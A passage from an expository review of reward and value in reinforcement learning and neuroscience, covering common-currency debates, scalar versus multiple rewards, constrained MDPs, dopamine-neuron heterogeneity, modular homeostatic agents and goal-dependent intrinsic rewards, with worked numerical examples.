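Sripada also argues that a learned policy conveys information about value, because following it brings the most reward. But that isn't enough for a common currency, which by Sripada's definition has to show how much better one option is than another. Policy weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0 identify the best action but don't show how much better it is than the others.

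Moving the common currency from choice to learning considerably weakens neuroeconomists' original claim that people and animals compare the values of their options when they choose. Hayden and Niv already grant that RL presupposes a common currency when it adds up different rewards, so on this point Sripada defends something they had not denied.

Sripada also proposes applying the currency to decision systems instead of options. Suppose a planning system values option A at 12 and option B at 4, while a habit system outputs only a recommendation to choose B. The brain can't compare 12 with a recommendation, but it can compare the value of following each system, given how accurate, fast and demanding each has been.

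Suppose the better option is worth 10 and the other 2. Planning finds the better one 95 per cent of the time but takes effort that subtracts 2 from its value, and habit finds it 80 per cent of the time without effort. Planning is then worth 9.6 − 2 = 7.6 and habit 8.4, so the brain should follow habit. If all the rewards are five times as large, planning is worth 46 and habit 42. If planning is no more accurate than habit, it isn't worth the effort however large the rewards are. Sripada cites experiments by Kool, Gershman and Cushman in which people planned more when the stakes were higher, but not in a task where planning brought no advantage.

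The same reasoning applies to heuristics. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people learn from experience which strategy works best for each kind of problem, taking into account the time it takes. A person might then use value to select the priority heuristic, then use that heuristic to choose a flat. Sripada concedes that in such cases people do not choose directly between the options by their value.

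This claim is substantial and has some good evidence behind it, but it differs from the original. It explains how someone decides whether to think hard about two flats, but leaves open whether they ever put the flats on one scale. People could even learn when to plan as a policy gradient learner would, without having a value for either system when they choose between them.

### Decoys

Adding an option can also change how people choose between the original ones. Suppose two job candidates each attract half the choices, A for the better personality and B for the better work ethic. When a third candidate, S, who closely resembles A, is added, B keeps about half the choices while A and S share the rest. This is called the "similarity effect".

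Standard utility theory cannot describe such choices with one fixed utility per candidate. Sripada replies that this theory uses value only to summarise consistent preferences, whereas neuroeconomists propose a mechanism that generates preferences, which may be inconsistent. Multi-attribute decision field theory describes one such mechanism, in which attention wanders between attributes and evidence accumulates for each option until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. B gains when attention is on work ethic, while A and S both gain when it is on personality, and which of those two gets ahead is random.

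Elimination by aspects, a heuristic that assigns no overall value to the options, makes the same prediction. If half of the choosers insist on a good personality, they eliminate B and split between A and S, while the other half insist on a good work ethic and take B. So we cannot use the similarity effect to decide between the two theories.

A decoy in the stricter sense is an option that is clearly worse than one of the others but makes that one more popular. Suppose A scores 8 for personality and 4 for work ethic, B scores 4 and 8, and the decoy scores 7 and 2, which is worse than A on both counts. One explanation is that people judge each attribute relative to its range among the options. Without the decoy, both ranges are 4 and both candidates score 12/4 = 3. The decoy stretches the range for work ethic to 6, which makes B's advantage there count for less:

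A = 8/4 + 4/6 = 2.67

B = 4/4 + 8/6 = 2.33

Hayden and Niv think decoy effects are evidence for learned policies, because a policy is a set of relative preferences, though they grant that valuing options relative to a range could also explain the effects. But relative preferences alone are not enough. Under the usual policy formula, adding a third action lowers the probabilities of A and B in equal proportion, so it cannot make A more likely relative to B. A learned policy also cannot guide a choice among three candidates whom the chooser has never met.

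The disagreement is partly about definitions. In the range model, A scores 3 in one set of candidates and 2.67 in another. Sripada can count this as a common currency because the candidates in each set share a scale, but it doesn't fit Hayden and Niv's definition of value as something an option has regardless of what it is compared with. Decoy effects are therefore good evidence against value as Hayden and Niv define it, but weak evidence about whether people use a temporary scale for the options in front of them.

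### What would refute the claim

Sripada writes that the common-currency view would be false if evidence overturned all or most of the mechanisms it relies on. That makes the view hard to refute, because evidence against one mechanism does not overturn the others. Testing each version of the view separately is more useful.

| Where the common scale operates | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
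| Comparing options during choice | Exchange rates between unlike goods fit together, even for pairs that the animal has never chosen between | Rates that reliably fail to fit together while the animal's needs and the options on offer stay the same |
| Learning | Extra food can make up for less water in strengthening an action | Food and water strengthen actions separately, at no stable rate of exchange |
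| Choosing between decision systems | People plan more when it earns enough extra reward to cover its cost | People plan more whenever stakes rise, even if planning brings no benefit |

Hayden and Niv also propose a test for neurons. If neurons encode value, they should respond to a new combination of two 0.1 ml offers of juice as they do to a single 0.2 ml offer. Their response should also stay the same when an experimenter makes the animal prefer one offer without changing its worth, for instance through repeated exposure. Combining different goods would make the test stricter. If a monkey likes 0.2 ml of grape juice as much as 0.6 ml of apple juice, the neurons should respond equally to those two offers even when the monkey has never seen them together.

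### Choosing a model of choice

A modeller should compute values when people or animals face new combinations of goods, when amounts vary continuously, or when needs change. Values are also the simplest way to explain why choices become slower and less predictable as the options get closer in worth. The modeller must also decide whether these values are absolute or depend on the other options available, and should include choices among three options if the difference matters.

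A ranking is enough to predict which of several familiar, certain outcomes an animal will take, but not whether it will take a gamble. Someone who ranks a holiday above a dinner and a dinner above nothing might or might not give up the dinner for an even chance of the holiday, depending on how much better the holiday is, which a ranking doesn't show. If the options share attributes and people look back and forth between the same attribute of different options, a heuristic that compares attributes may describe the choice process better than values or ranks do.

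A model that learns actions directly suits skills and habits that an animal repeats many times in stable conditions, and games in which being unpredictable is an advantage. Such a model will usually fit the training data about as well as one that learns values, so the modeller needs to test new pairings to tell them apart. Suppose an animal learns to choose A, worth 3, over B, worth 2, and separately to choose C, worth 5, over D, worth 4. If it is then offered A and D, it should take D if it has learned absolute values, but A if it has learned only what to do or how each option compares with its usual partner.

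## Deciding whether one teaching signal is enough

An animal could learn about food and water from separate rewards and still compare them on one scale when it chooses. So after deciding how the animal chooses, the modeller still has to decide how many reward signals train it. The standard model uses one, and a single prediction error corrects every estimate. Some critics argue that no single reward could express what an animal is trying to do. Others accept that one might, but doubt that brains learn from only one.

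### What a single reward can express

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences among histories (sequences of observations and actions) and among gambles over histories. They prove that a single reward function can express those preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

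| Axiom | What it requires | How an animal could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two histories, the animal prefers one or is indifferent | It has no way to weigh a meal against company |
| Transitivity | Preferences never run in a circle | It takes juice over water, water over milk and milk over juice |
| Independence | Mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice doesn't change the preference | It prefers resting to foraging, but prefers a coin toss between the two to certain rest |
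| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | It refuses any chance of death, however small, for any amount of food |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same event before two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on the event | It prefers food to water, but a meal beforehand reverses the preference |

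If all five hold, the utility u of an event t followed by a history h is

u(t, h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

This is the usual discounted return, except that the discount factor can differ between events. The reward function is unique apart from its unit, and the theorem has a computer-checked proof.

The first four axioms guarantee a utility for every complete history. A modeller could define the reward for each event as the amount by which it raises that utility, but this reward might depend on everything that had happened before. Temporal indifference makes the reward depend only on the current event.

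Hunger and thirst seem to break this axiom. Suppose food has a utility of 2 and water 1, and an hour's wait multiplies the gap between them by a factor of 0.9. If a large meal instead makes the animal prefer water by 0.5, the meal's factor would have to be −0.5, which the axiom forbids. The problem disappears if the animal's observations include its hunger, because eating when hungry and eating when full are then different events with different rewards. Changing needs are therefore evidence against a single reward only when the modeller has left them out of the state.

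Bowling and colleagues also consider the objection that people often choose irrationally. They reply that a person can have a rational goal and pursue it badly. This reply works for a designer who knows the goal in advance. Someone studying animals has to infer the goal from behaviour, and so needs independent evidence of what the animal was trying to do before dismissing circular preferences as bad execution.

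Hamidi and Deacon give a different argument against completeness. Evolution fills different niches with organisms that nobody can rank against each other, such as grass and grasshoppers, so they conclude that its products have no complete ordering of outcomes. But the axiom concerns one agent's preferences, and a grasshopper may rank all its own prospects even though there is no fact about whether it is better than grass.

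### Many needs, one number

Having many needs does not by itself rule out a single reward. Keramati and Gutkin's drive function combines any number of deficits into one number, and Hamidi and Deacon accept that multiple needs alone do not refute the reward hypothesis. They add that a modeller can handle weights that change with context by including the context in the state.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that only minimises hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. They write that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". They also expect many rewards other than hunger reduction, such as survival time or avoidance of pain, to produce much the same abilities. If they are right,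 we can infer very little about a squirrel's reward from its abilities, so the hypothesis is of limited help in finding out what motivates squirrels.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a fixed weighted sum misses some of the best compromises, such as a balanced supply of food and water. This is a good argument against weighted sums, but a single reward could take another form, such as 1 for getting enough of both and 0 otherwise.

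Vamplew and colleagues' biological arguments have a similar gap. They argue that a single reward signal could not combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. But a model can give a burn a large negative reward now and a missed meal a negative reward that starts later and grows. They also note that how the brain values food relative to water changes with hunger and thirst. To capture this, a model needs to include hunger and thirst in its state, not add a second reward.

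The stronger argument for more than one teaching signal, which also underlies the Reward Bases model, is that an agent that learns about each reward separately can adjust at once when its needs change. This is an advantage even when a single reward could express the goal perfectly.

The two groups also agree more than their titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution selects only for reproductive fitness, and that this has produced animals with many internal rewards. Silver and colleagues could accept those internal rewards as part of the solution to a problem defined by one reward. Describing the animal with one reward is more useful for explaining why it evolved its internal rewards, while describing it with many is more useful for explaining how it learns from them.

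### When two rewards do more than one

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some goals cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action, and gave an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) asked how much more several rewards could express. There, a plan is acceptable if its expected total for each reward meets the minimum set for that reward.

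This example adapts one of Miura's to an animal. Each morning and evening, a vole can either forage or rest. It should forage once a day, because never foraging would starve it and foraging twice would expose it to too many predators. Each trip brings 1 unit of food and 1 of danger. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals for both food and danger are as follows.

| Plan | Discounted total of food, and of danger |
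|---|---|
| Never forage | 0 |
| Forage every evening | 4.7 |
| Forage every morning | 5.3 |
| Forage at both times | 10 |

Only the two middle plans meet a requirement of at least 2 units of food and at most 8 of danger. Assigning one reward to each trip cannot make exactly those two plans optimal. For foraging only in the morning to be optimal, the morning trip's reward must be at least 0 and the evening trip's at most 0. For foraging only in the evening to be optimal too, the morning trip's reward must also be at most 0 and the evening trip's at least 0. Both rewards must therefore be 0, which makes all four plans equally good.

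Miura proves that several rewards, each with a minimum, can pick out any set of fixed plans, provided that no acceptable plan leads to exactly the same discounted visits as an unacceptable one. If plans can involve chance, it must also be true that no unacceptable plan is a blend of acceptable ones. The proof may use a separate reward for every plan it rules out. This makes the result less useful in biology, because a modeller who can add a reward for each thing an animal doesn't do can describe any behaviour without explaining it.

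A simpler solution is for the vole to also remember whether it has already foraged today. If that memory is part of the state, the reward can be 1 for a morning trip, 1.11 for an evening trip that is the first of the day (the extra 0.11 offsets the delay), and −1 for a second trip. Both acceptable plans are then optimal, and the other two are worse. Bowling and colleagues trace the original problem to temporal indifference and report that constructing a suitable state resolves it.

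### A budget for risk

A better state does not help if the goal includes a limit on an average. Hamidi and Deacon give the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping risk within a "survival budget". Suppose a day of resting brings no food and no risk, a day of foraging brings 10 units of food and a risk of 0.2, and expected risk may not exceed 0.1 a day. If the animal forages with probability p, it gets 10p units of food a day on average at a risk of 0.2p, so it does best by foraging half the time and collecting an average of 5 units a day.

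Now try to express this goal as one reward, by subtracting a penalty of λ for each unit of risk:

10p − 0.2λp = p(10 − 0.2λ)

The animal should always forage if λ is below 50 and always rest if λ is above 50. At exactly 50, every value of p gives zero, so foraging half the time only ties with the other plans, and no value of λ makes it the unique best choice.

This is a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximises one reward while keeping the expected totals of others above set levels. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains why the critical penalty, here 50, does not solve the problem, though it may seem to. That penalty correctly weighs risk against food at the limit, but an agent that receives the combined reward has no reason to stop there.

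The preferences behind the budget also break two of the axioms, independence and continuity. The animal prefers resting to constant foraging, because constant foraging is over budget. If each option is mixed with a half chance of resting, the preference reverses, which violates independence. Foraging half the time is within budget and yields 5 units, while resting still yields none. Continuity fails because half-time foraging is better than resting, and resting is better than constant foraging, but no gamble between half-time and constant foraging is exactly as good as resting. Even a slight chance of constant foraging puts the animal over budget.

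Hamidi and Deacon take this to be the normal form of a bodily need. They argue that temperature, acidity and water all have lethal limits, so a drive is more like a minimum to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. Their premise is right, but a lethal limit is not a limit on an average. A mammal with an even chance of a body temperature of 24 °C or 50 °C has an expected temperature of 37 °C, which satisfies any sensible constraint on the expectation, yet either temperature would put it in mortal danger. The danger depends on the animal's actual temperature, which an ordinary state can record.

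Limits on averages also fit animals badly because they make the risk an agent can take depend on how often it might have started somewhere safer, which should not matter to an animal that has already started in the riskier place. In the two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, an agent that starts on the right gains 1 unit of credit towards its limit, and one that starts on the left can make a rewarding move that uses up 1 unit. If the agent starts on the left three quarters of the time, it may make the move on only a third of those occasions. If it starts there half the time, it may make the move every time.

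### Letting death end the reward

A more natural way to make a reward-maximising animal careful is to have death end its rewards. Suppose an animal earns a reward of 1 for each day it survives, with no discounting. It starves if it goes two days without food, and each day of foraging carries a 0.2 chance of death. It did not eat yesterday, so it has to forage today.

| Plan | Expected days of survival |
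|---|---|
| Rest | 0 |
| Forage every day | 4 |
| Forage every other day | 8 |

Foraging daily gives 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which adds up to 4. An animal that forages every other day takes the risk half as often, so it can expect to live twice as long. Like the animal with the risk budget, it forages on half of all days, but it has a single reward and forages only when it has to, never at random.

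A researcher who saw only the average could not tell the two animals apart, but they should react differently to changes. If the risk of a trip rises to 0.25, the animal with the budget should cut its foraging to 40 per cent of days, while the one avoiding starvation should still go every other day. If instead one meal starts to last three days, the animal avoiding starvation should forage on a third of days. The one with the budget should continue to forage on half, because its goal is to collect as much food as the budget allows.

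When a single animal risks its own death, the model with one reward is usually better because it explains why the animal is cautious and makes caution depend on hunger. A constraint makes more sense when somebody other than the learner sets an average limit, such as an experimenter who restricts how many shocks a rat may receive per session, or when the modeller wants to summarise behaviour without specifying how bad risk is for the animal. A constraint may also be a good description if an animal keeps its average exposure to risk steady while the food on offer changes, though this would be surprising and would need its own explanation.

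### Differences between dopamine neurons

Even if one reward could express an animal's goal, its brain might use several. In the textbook theory, every dopamine neuron broadcasts the same prediction error, but recordings show that the neurons differ. If they signal prediction errors at all, which is in doubt, the differences could reflect several rewards or a more detailed prediction of one. If there is only one reward, two equally valuable outcomes that arrive when the animal expects them should produce the same pattern of responses across the neurons, even if individual neurons respond differently from one another.

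One difference is in how optimistic the neurons' predictions are. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues, in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, analysed the responses of dopamine neurons in mice that received drops of varying size. Some neurons treated a medium-sized drop as better than expected and others treated the same drop as worse. In their model, each neuron belongs to a channel that learns at one rate, α⁺, from positive errors and at another, α⁻, from negative ones. Suppose a cue leads to 10 units of juice or nothing, with even odds. The channel's prediction V stops moving when the two kinds of error balance:

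α⁺(10 − V) = α⁻V, so V = 10α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻)

A channel that learns four times as fast when a reward is larger than predicted as when it is smaller settles on a prediction of 8 units. One with the opposite bias settles on 2, and a balanced one settles on 5. If the mouse then gets 5 units, their prediction errors are −3, +3 and 0. Together the channels describe the whole range of possible rewards, while the standard model keeps only the average. All of them learn from the same juice, so this is a more detailed prediction of one reward.

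Learning the range of possible outcomes could serve some of the purposes for which modellers introduce several rewards. The small bird at dusk needs to know whether a feeding site might yield 6 units. It can't tell this from an average of 3, but it can from a learned range of outcomes, which it can combine with its energy reserves when it chooses.

*A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity* (2024), by Rachel Lee and colleagues, addresses another way that dopamine neurons vary. As mice run through a virtual maze, different neurons respond to position, movement or visual cues, but they respond much more similarly to the reward itself. Lee and colleagues propose that each neuron signals the error in one part of the value estimate. Suppose the mouse's position contributes 0.3 to the estimate and a cue contributes 0.6. If the first rises to 0.4 and the second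 falls to 0.5, the total stays the same and an ordinary error would be zero, but one neuron signals +0.1 and another −0.1. This challenges the idea of a uniform error signal. Hamidi and Deacon cite the work as a challenge to scalar reward, but the model has a single reward and splits only the prediction into parts.

Two studies from 2025 also consider when reward arrives. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Paul Masset and colleagues found that individual dopamine neurons in mice discounted future reward at different rates, and that a neuron's rate in one task was correlated with its rate in another. Having several rates helps because a single discounted value doesn't distinguish a reward's size from its delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a value of 0.81 could mean a reward of 1 two steps away or a reward of 0.9 one step away. A second neuron with a factor of 0.5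 would show 0.25 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, by Margarida Sousa and colleagues, combines these differences in discounting with differences in sensitivity to reward size. Sousa's team could use less than half a second of the neurons' response to a cue to reconstruct a map of how much reward was likely and when. In both studies, the neurons make a richer prediction of a single reward.

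The best evidence for more than one teaching signal comes from experiments that switch one reward for another of equal worth, which Thorsten Kahnt and Geoffrey Schoenbaum discuss in a 2025 review, *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value*. Dopamine neurons in rats respond when, for example, chocolate milk arrives in place of equally good vanilla milk, and the human midbrain responds to similar switches between food smells. If both flavours counted toward a single reward, the error should be 1 − 1 = 0. If each flavour had its own reward, the errors would be +1 for chocolate and −1 for vanilla, and the average response would be positive because dopamine neurons can raise their firing further than they can lower it.

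The response could instead be an error about the flavour itself, which would help the animal learn what is coming without rewarding it. Kahnt and Schoenbaum favour a broad teaching signal like this, which carries information beyond value. To tell a sensory error from a second reward, a researcher could let the rat drink its fill of chocolate milk and then repeat the switch. An error in chocolate reward should shrink, because chocolate is now worth less to the rat, but a purely sensory error should not. The monkey neurons that responded differently to juice and banana are more direct evidence for separate rewards, though the sample was small.

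Brain chemistry cannot settle whether one teaching signal is enough. Vamplew and colleagues rightly point out that a brain could use one chemical for prediction errors and still pursue several objectives, since dopamine can teach different things in different parts of the brain. Hamidi and Deacon cite 2025 work by Weber and colleagues on independent pathways that carry reward signals from the body towards the dopamine system, but those signals could still be combined into one total.

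### One learner for each need

If a brain uses separate rewards, it should benefit from doing so. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) used simulations to look for such a benefit in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agent lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different corner. It could see the nine squares around it and the levels of its four internal stores. Each store had a setpoint of 5, started at 0.5 and lost 0.004 per step. The agent had one life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

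One version of the agent was a single neural network whose reward was the fall in Keramati and Gutkin's drive over all four stores, with n = 4 and m = 2. The other version had four smaller networks, or modules, each with the same inputs but a reward based on its own store. To choose a move, this version added up the four modules' values for each direction and usually took the direction with the highest total. It had four teaching signals but still compared actions on one scale. This is the reverse of Sripada's proposal, in which the common currency may operate only during learning.

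The comparison was fair in several respects. Both versions had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and the researchers chose a discount factor of 0.5 because it suited the single learner best. They measured how far the stores were from their setpoints during the second half of the run.

The two kinds of agent differed most in how much exploration they needed. RL agents usually need to make many random moves at first, or they settle on the first tolerable plan they find. The single learner did better as Dulberg and colleagues lengthened this random phase, up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners with a random phase of one step and 1 per cent random moves from then on.

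Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one module exploits what it has learned, the others get to explore. When the food module wins, the whole agent goes to the food corner, and the water module learns about places it would never have chosen to visit. Once the agent has eaten, the food module's values fall and another module takes over. This was still a hypothesis in 2022. The follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents again explored without outside prompting, coped with changing environments and kept their stores balanced as the number of needs grew. Its supporting analysis attributes the last two advantages to this built-in exploration and to more efficient representation.

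The 2022 experiment also tested robustness, by fixing the fourth store at 20 halfway through the run. The single learner then managed the other three stores badly and showed no clear recovery, while the modular agent carried on almost undisturbed. But this result may owe as much to the reward function as to the modules. A store fixed at 20 is 15 units from its setpoint, and under the single learner's drive function that deviation swamps the rest. Suppose the other three stores are each 1 unit short, and the agent fills one of them:

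Fourth store at its setpoint: √3 − √2 = 0.32

Fourth store fixed at 20: √(15⁴ + 3) − √(15⁴ + 2) = 0.002

The same meal has become about 140 times less rewarding. The modular agent gets a reward of 1 from it in both cases, because each module's drive is the square of its own deviation. A fairer comparison would use a single learner whose reward was the fall in the sum of those squares. The fixed store would then cancel out, and any remaining difference would be due to the modules. This problem affects the exploration result less, because while all four needs are equally unmet, the single learner's reward for any small improvement is half the modular agent's.

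Adding up the modules' values can also lead to bad choices, because each module learns how much it could get if it controlled every later move, which it does not. Suppose an agent stands at a junction with food, water and salt each one step away in different directions. Each is worth 1 the first time the agent reaches it, and γ is 0.9. If the agent goes to the food, the food module's value is 1. Water and salt are then two steps away, so their modules' values are 0.81 each, and the total is 2.62. If the agent stays where it is, each module's value is 0.9, because it is calculated as if the agent will go to that module's resource next. The total is then 2.7, so the agent stays at the junction and gets nothing.

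In 2003, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars described a remedy in which each module learns the value of what the whole agent actually does. The agent would then leave the junction, because staying there forever is worth nothing to any module. But these values depend on the agent's past habits, so they can mislead it when its needs change, as with the rat that had always turned left for food. A modeller who gives each need its own learner therefore has to specify what each learner assumes about the others, and should check the model at such a junction and after a sudden change of need.

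## Modelling goals that people set for themselves

A handful of bodily needs might explain why someone eats, drinks and looks for shade, but not why the same person does a crossword on the train or climbs a mountain on holiday. Juechems and Summerfield point out that people work hard at tasks whose only apparent reward is finishing them, and sometimes carry on even when they know that finishing will leave them worse off. The modeller has to make reward depend on the goal instead of assigning a fixed reward to crosswords, because a completed grid matters mainly to the person who has decided to complete it.

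### Goals as learned setpoints

Juechems and Summerfield propose that goals work much like the body's setpoints. People acquire setpoints on dimensions such as financial stability, moral worth and physical health, and reward is the fall in the distance to them, as it is for hunger in the homeostatic model. If x is the person's position and g is the goal, then

rₜ₊₁ = d(xₜ, g) − d(xₜ₊₁, g)

If someone with $600 wants to save $1,000, a $100 deposit cuts the distance to the goal from $400 to $300, which is a reward of 100. The same deposit gives no reward to a person with no savings goal. A person's position can also change without any action, since unpaid credit-card debt grows just as thirst does.

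The main argument for the proposal is that goals make planning easier. In a standard RL model, a student choosing a career has to search an enormous number of possible futures for the most rewarding one. Juechems and Summerfield think it more likely that the student decides to become a lawyer and then does whatever brings that closer, such as studying for exams instead of going out. But a goal helps only once the student has chosen it, and choosing law over medicine still requires comparing some of the futures that the goal was supposed to let the student avoid searching.

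Applying the equation to goals also takes more care than applying it to bodily needs. If x is a climber's altitude and g is the height of the summit, each metre of descent cancels the reward for a metre of ascent. So x has to record whether the climber has reached the summit rather than the climber's current altitude. The exponents that suit hunger may also not suit goals. With a squared distance, the last four steps to a goal give rewards of 7, 5, 3 and 1, which implies that a runner cares least about the final metres.

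A bigger difference is that people can change their goals. Suppose someone adopts a goal that is 10 units away. If the model counted the new distance as a loss, adopting the goal would give a reward of −10, and reaching it would only bring the total back to zero. Giving up would do the same immediately, so nobody should adopt a goal. The equation above avoids this by measuring both distances to the same goal, but it rewards people for switching goals back and forth. A person could walk to a café ten streets away, adopt the goal of being at home, walk back, and repeat this for ever, with a reward of 10 each way. Progress can guide someone who already has a goal, but something else must help select the goal.

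There is some evidence that brains track the distance to a target. In an experiment that Juechems and Summerfield describe, Kolling and colleagues multiplied people's winnings from a series of gambles if the winnings reached a set total. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which also tracked imbalance in the zoo task, reflected how far people were from the total, given how many gambles were left. But reaching the total paid extra, so someone who cared only about money would need the same information.

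Juechems and Summerfield accept that goals don't explain some of what people do, such as buying shoes on impulse or lingering at a party after they have done their social duty.

### Picking the best option as a goal

In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) tested a much simpler goal, picking the best option available. Having this goal might explain why the same outcome can please or disappoint. In their example, someone orders chocolate ice cream over vanilla, then is disappointed with it after noticing that the cart also has pistachio, which they like even more.

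The usual explanation is range adaptation, in which people rescale each outcome by the best and worst outcomes on offer:

rescaled reward = (r − worst) / (best − worst)

If the person rates vanilla 2, chocolate 6 and pistachio 10, chocolate scores 1 beside vanilla alone but only 0.5 once pistachio appears. Molinaro and Collins instead mix the outside reward with an internal reward for reaching the goal:

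r = (1 − ω) × outside reward + ω × goal reward

The goal reward is 1 if the person got the best outcome available and 0 otherwise, and ω sets how much the goal counts.

They first reanalysed data from 935 people in three earlier studies. In the largest study, Bavard and colleagues had 800 people learn to choose within pairs of symbols. Usually, one symbol in each pair gave points 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. The reward was 10 points in some pairs and only 1 in others. People later chose between the worse symbol from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They picked the more valuable symbol only 42 per cent of the time.

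Both models predict this mistake. Range adaptation rescales a win to 1 whether it gave 10 points or 1, so the two symbols are worth 0.25 and 0.75. In the goal model, with points divided by 10 and ω at its fitted average of 0.56, they are worth 0.25 and 0.45.

To tell the models apart, Molinaro and Collins ran a new experiment with 50 people and two sets of three symbols. Each set had a low symbol worth about 14 points, a middle one worth about 50 and a high one worth about 86, and people saw how many points every available symbol gave. Sometimes all three symbols of a set appeared together. When only two appeared, the first set's middle symbol always came with the low one, and the second set's middle symbol always came with the high one.

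Range adaptation gives both middle symbols a value of (50 − 14)/(86 − 14) = 0.5. The goal model values them differently because the first set's middle symbol was the best available in half of its appearances and the second set's never was. At the fitted average of ω = 0.46, their values are 0.50 and 0.27. When people had to choose between the two, they chose the first set's symbol 76 per cent of the time. They also rated it at 56 points on average and the other at 39, although both were worth the same number of points. A replication with 55 people and a control experiment with 50 showed the same pattern.

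The table shows the average probability that each model produced a person's choices. Other models account for the rest.

| Data | People | Goal model | Range adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs paying 10 points or 1 | 800 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Large and small gains and losses | 60 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Gains and losses, with 47 patients who had schizophrenia or a related disorder | 75 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| New experiment | 50 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

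The older data hardly distinguish the two explanations, and one dataset slightly favours range adaptation. The new experiment is strong evidence against range adaptation if people rescale over all three symbols in a set. But if they treat each pair as a separate context, range adaptation also favours the first set's middle symbol, because that symbol would score 1 beside the low symbol, while the second set's middle symbol would score 0 beside the high one. Molinaro and Collins therefore ran a control experiment that kept the missing symbol and its payout on the screen but didn't let people choose it, and people still preferred the first set's middle symbol.

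The link between the internal reward and goals is less certain. Nobody asked the participants what they were trying to do. The model bases the goal reward on whether an outcome was better than the others, so a person who merely ranked outcomes would behave much like one pursuing a goal. Molinaro and Collins leave a direct comparison with a rank-based model to future studies.

### Learning from an assigned goal

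In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems*, Molinaro and Collins (2023) told people what the goal was. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, it produced an abstract image that the experimenters had labelled "goal" just before the trial, while a wrong answer produced one labelled "nongoal".

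People learned from the goal images, but less well than from points. When the images changed on every trial, 90 people got 79 per cent of answers right with points and 65 per cent with images. When the same two images were used throughout, another 93 people got 79 per cent right with points and 76 per cent with images. The experimenters chose these goals, so the results show how people learn from an arbitrary goal, not from one they set for themselves.

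Forgetting which image was the goal explains little of the gap. Participants had to press a separate key to "collect" each goal image, and they did so correctly about 95 per cent of the time even when the images kept changing.

*Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) offers a different explanation. At first, a person has to hold the goal in working memory, which keeps a small amount of information ready for immediate use, and this leaves less room for learning the keys. With practice, the person may replace the full image with a short rule, such as "anything purple", and eventually apply it without effort.

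They tested this by varying how many goal images a block contained. Among 54 people, learning got worse as the number rose from one to four, though they recognised the goal images equally well throughout. More images could also have caused more confusion, so a second experiment, with 51 people, kept the number of goals at four, among eight figures that differed in shape, colour and fill. In some blocks one feature identified the goals, such as being filled. In others people needed all three features, as they would if the goals were filled purple squares, filled yellow triangles, empty purple triangles and empty yellow squares. People learned the keys better when one feature was enough, by a little under half a standard deviation of the individual differences.

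Repetition alone did not improve accuracy. In a further experiment with 51 people, the same goal images appeared on 75, 50 or 25 per cent of trials, and accuracy was 66, 61 and 64 per cent respectively. Contradictory labels lowered accuracy: another 51 people scored 55 per cent when an image was the goal on half the trials and the nongoal on the rest, compared with 62 per cent when the labels stayed the same.

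These experiments are good evidence that simple goals are easier to learn from, but weaker evidence that the rule moves into long-term memory, because a short rule would also take up less room in working memory. Molinaro and Collins add that people learned better in conditions where they collected the goal image faster, but an easily recognised image could improve both learning and speed.

A modeller can represent the gap between goal images and points as a difference in learning rate or in reward. The 2025 analysis gives goal images a lower learning rate than points. The 2023 conference paper had suggested that goal images may also be less rewarding, and participants reported that points felt better. The two explanations are hard to tell apart early in learning. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1, the first success raises an action's value from 0 to 0.1, and halving either number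 reduces that increase to 0.05. But after many successes, the value approaches 1 if only the learning rate is halved, and 0.5 if only the reward is halved.

If people compress their goals, a model may also need to separate the goal they state from the rule they apply. Molinaro and Collins mention the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of "value capture", in which people drift from a rich value towards a simple measure of it. For instance, someone who wants to be fit may come to be rewarded by a step count.

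### A brain signal for success

When someone wins a dollar or learns that an answer was correct, electrodes on the scalp detect a burst of positive voltage about 200 to 500 milliseconds later. Researchers call this the Reward Positivity. It is larger when the good news is more surprising, and most researchers have interpreted it as a reward prediction error. James Cavanagh and Clay Holroyd argue in *The Reward Positivity Signals a Goal Prediction Error* that it responds to abstract signs of success rather than to pleasant outcomes as such.

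In Neuroscience News' *How the Brain Distinguishes Instant Treats from Long-Term Triumphs*, Cavanagh illustrates the difference between a reward and a goal with a customer who chooses water over soda. The sugar in the soda would be the reward, but the customer's goal is to be healthy. This distinction could change how researchers interpret the smaller signal that people with depression tend to have. It might reflect a problem with pursuing goals instead of a loss of pleasure.

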